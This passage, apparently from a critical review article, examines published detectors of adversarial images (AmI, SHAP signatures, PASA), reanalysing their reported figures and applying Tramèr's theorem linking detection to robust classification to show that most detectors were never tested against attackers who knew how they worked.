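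At this setting, an alarm carries almost no information about whether an image fooled the original network. Of the images that AmI flagged, 21% had fooled it, compared with about 20% of all 6,705 images. The altered network named the right person in only 437 of the 6,705 images (6.5%), and in none of the 1,320 that had fooled the original. It had mostly stopped recognising faces, so it disagreed with the original network on nearly every image.

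The 5,385 images were failed attacks, not clean photographs. A change too small to fool the original network may still change the altered one's prediction, so the false-alarm rate on clean photographs could be lower than 92%. Ma and Ye do not report that rate for β = 5 or for any of the settings that restored the published detection rates. They criticise Tao and colleagues for testing only on attacked images, but the original paper does give false-alarm rates for clean photographs. Those rates are of little use, however, if the published detection rates require a different setting.

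The two columns of counts are not directly comparable because they must cover different sets of images. Only 13 of the 4,264 images in the first column fooled the original network, compared with 1,320 of the 6,705 in the second, and β can't explain the difference because it has no effect on that network. Ma and Ye describe the 4,264 as attacks "carried out successfully", yet the original network classified nearly all of them correctly.

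### Different software, different verdicts

Ma and Ye also ran AmI on different operating systems and with two neural network frameworks, Caffe and PyTorch. They report that it caught two of three attacks with PyTorch on Windows, none of four with Caffe on Linux and two of four with PyTorch on a Mac. The Windows figure should be three of three by their own five cases, because the two networks disagreed on all three images.

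Four people appear in all three tests:

| Person's number | Windows, PyTorch | Linux, Caffe | Mac, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | False alarm | Missed | Missed |
| 441 | False alarm | Missed | Missed |
| 1997 | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| 2557 | Caught | Missed | Caught |

The original network identified the first two people correctly on Windows and incorrectly on the other systems, so some of the variation comes from the face recognition network and not from AmI. Ma and Ye suggest that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy, but that can't explain the difference between Windows and the Mac, which both used PyTorch. The test used too few images to show how large the effect is, but a detector would be hard to rely on if its result for an image may depend on the computer.

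### Attackers who know the detector

AmI's failure was not unusual. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a theorem that makes such failures easier to anticipate. Suppose a detector labels a clean image correctly and, for every change up to size d, either rejects the changed image or still labels it correctly. One can then build a classifier that withstands every change up to d/2:

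1. If the detector accepts the changed image, use its label, which must be right.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within d/2 for an image that it accepts. The search can't come up empty, because the clean image is within range.
3. Use the label of whatever the search finds. That image is at most d/2 + d/2 = d from the clean one, so its label must be right too.

The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Detector results that imply a classifier far better than any known one therefore deserve suspicion, although the theorem does not prove them wrong.

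Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied such a classifier. Those 12 include all three activation-based detectors that Yang and colleagues compared with ML-LOO. For example, the published results for the Mahalanobis detector imply a classifier with at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each pixel by 10/255. The best classifier at the time reached 59%. One of the two exceptions was Jha and colleagues' method of masking the pixels with the highest attribution scores. It passed because its implied accuracy on ImageNet was only 30%, below the 55% of the best classifier.

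Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the researchers tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks and treated the results as if they applied to all attacks. Testing on held-out attacks does not solve this problem, because those attacks were not designed to evade the detector either.

Fidel and colleagues write that they generally followed the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which focuses on attackers who adapt to the defence and describes tests without them as "of very limited utility". But Fidel and colleagues left such attackers to future work, saying that adapting an attack to SHAP signatures is not trivial because the computation of SHAP values is not differentiable.

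That remark does not establish any protection. A non-differentiable calculation may hinder gradient-based attacks, but the inputs that would fool the detector still exist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* makes the same point about defences that hide a model's gradients. Some attacks, such as Boundary, don't use gradients. The high AUROC for SHAP signatures therefore measures performance against attackers who were not trying to avoid detection.

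Other work on explanation-based detection has the same gap. In *Explanation-based Adversarial Detection with Noise Reduction*, Su, Yang and colleagues compare an image's attribution map before and after removing noise, and report detection rates of about 99% on five attacks. They call their test white-box, but the attacks they describe target only the classifier.

*PASA* (2024) did test its detector against attackers who knew how it worked. The detector adds noise to an image and measures how much the logits and attribution scores change. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.69, while the attacks still fooled the classifier every time. A simple version of ML-LOO fell from 0.68 to 0.59 on the same images, although the attacks were designed to evade PASA. Making each image took 28 seconds instead of 0.065, so the detector did slow the attacker down. The paper calls PASA's performance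 still competitive, but the 0.69 comes from the developers' own attack, and an outsider with more time might push it lower.
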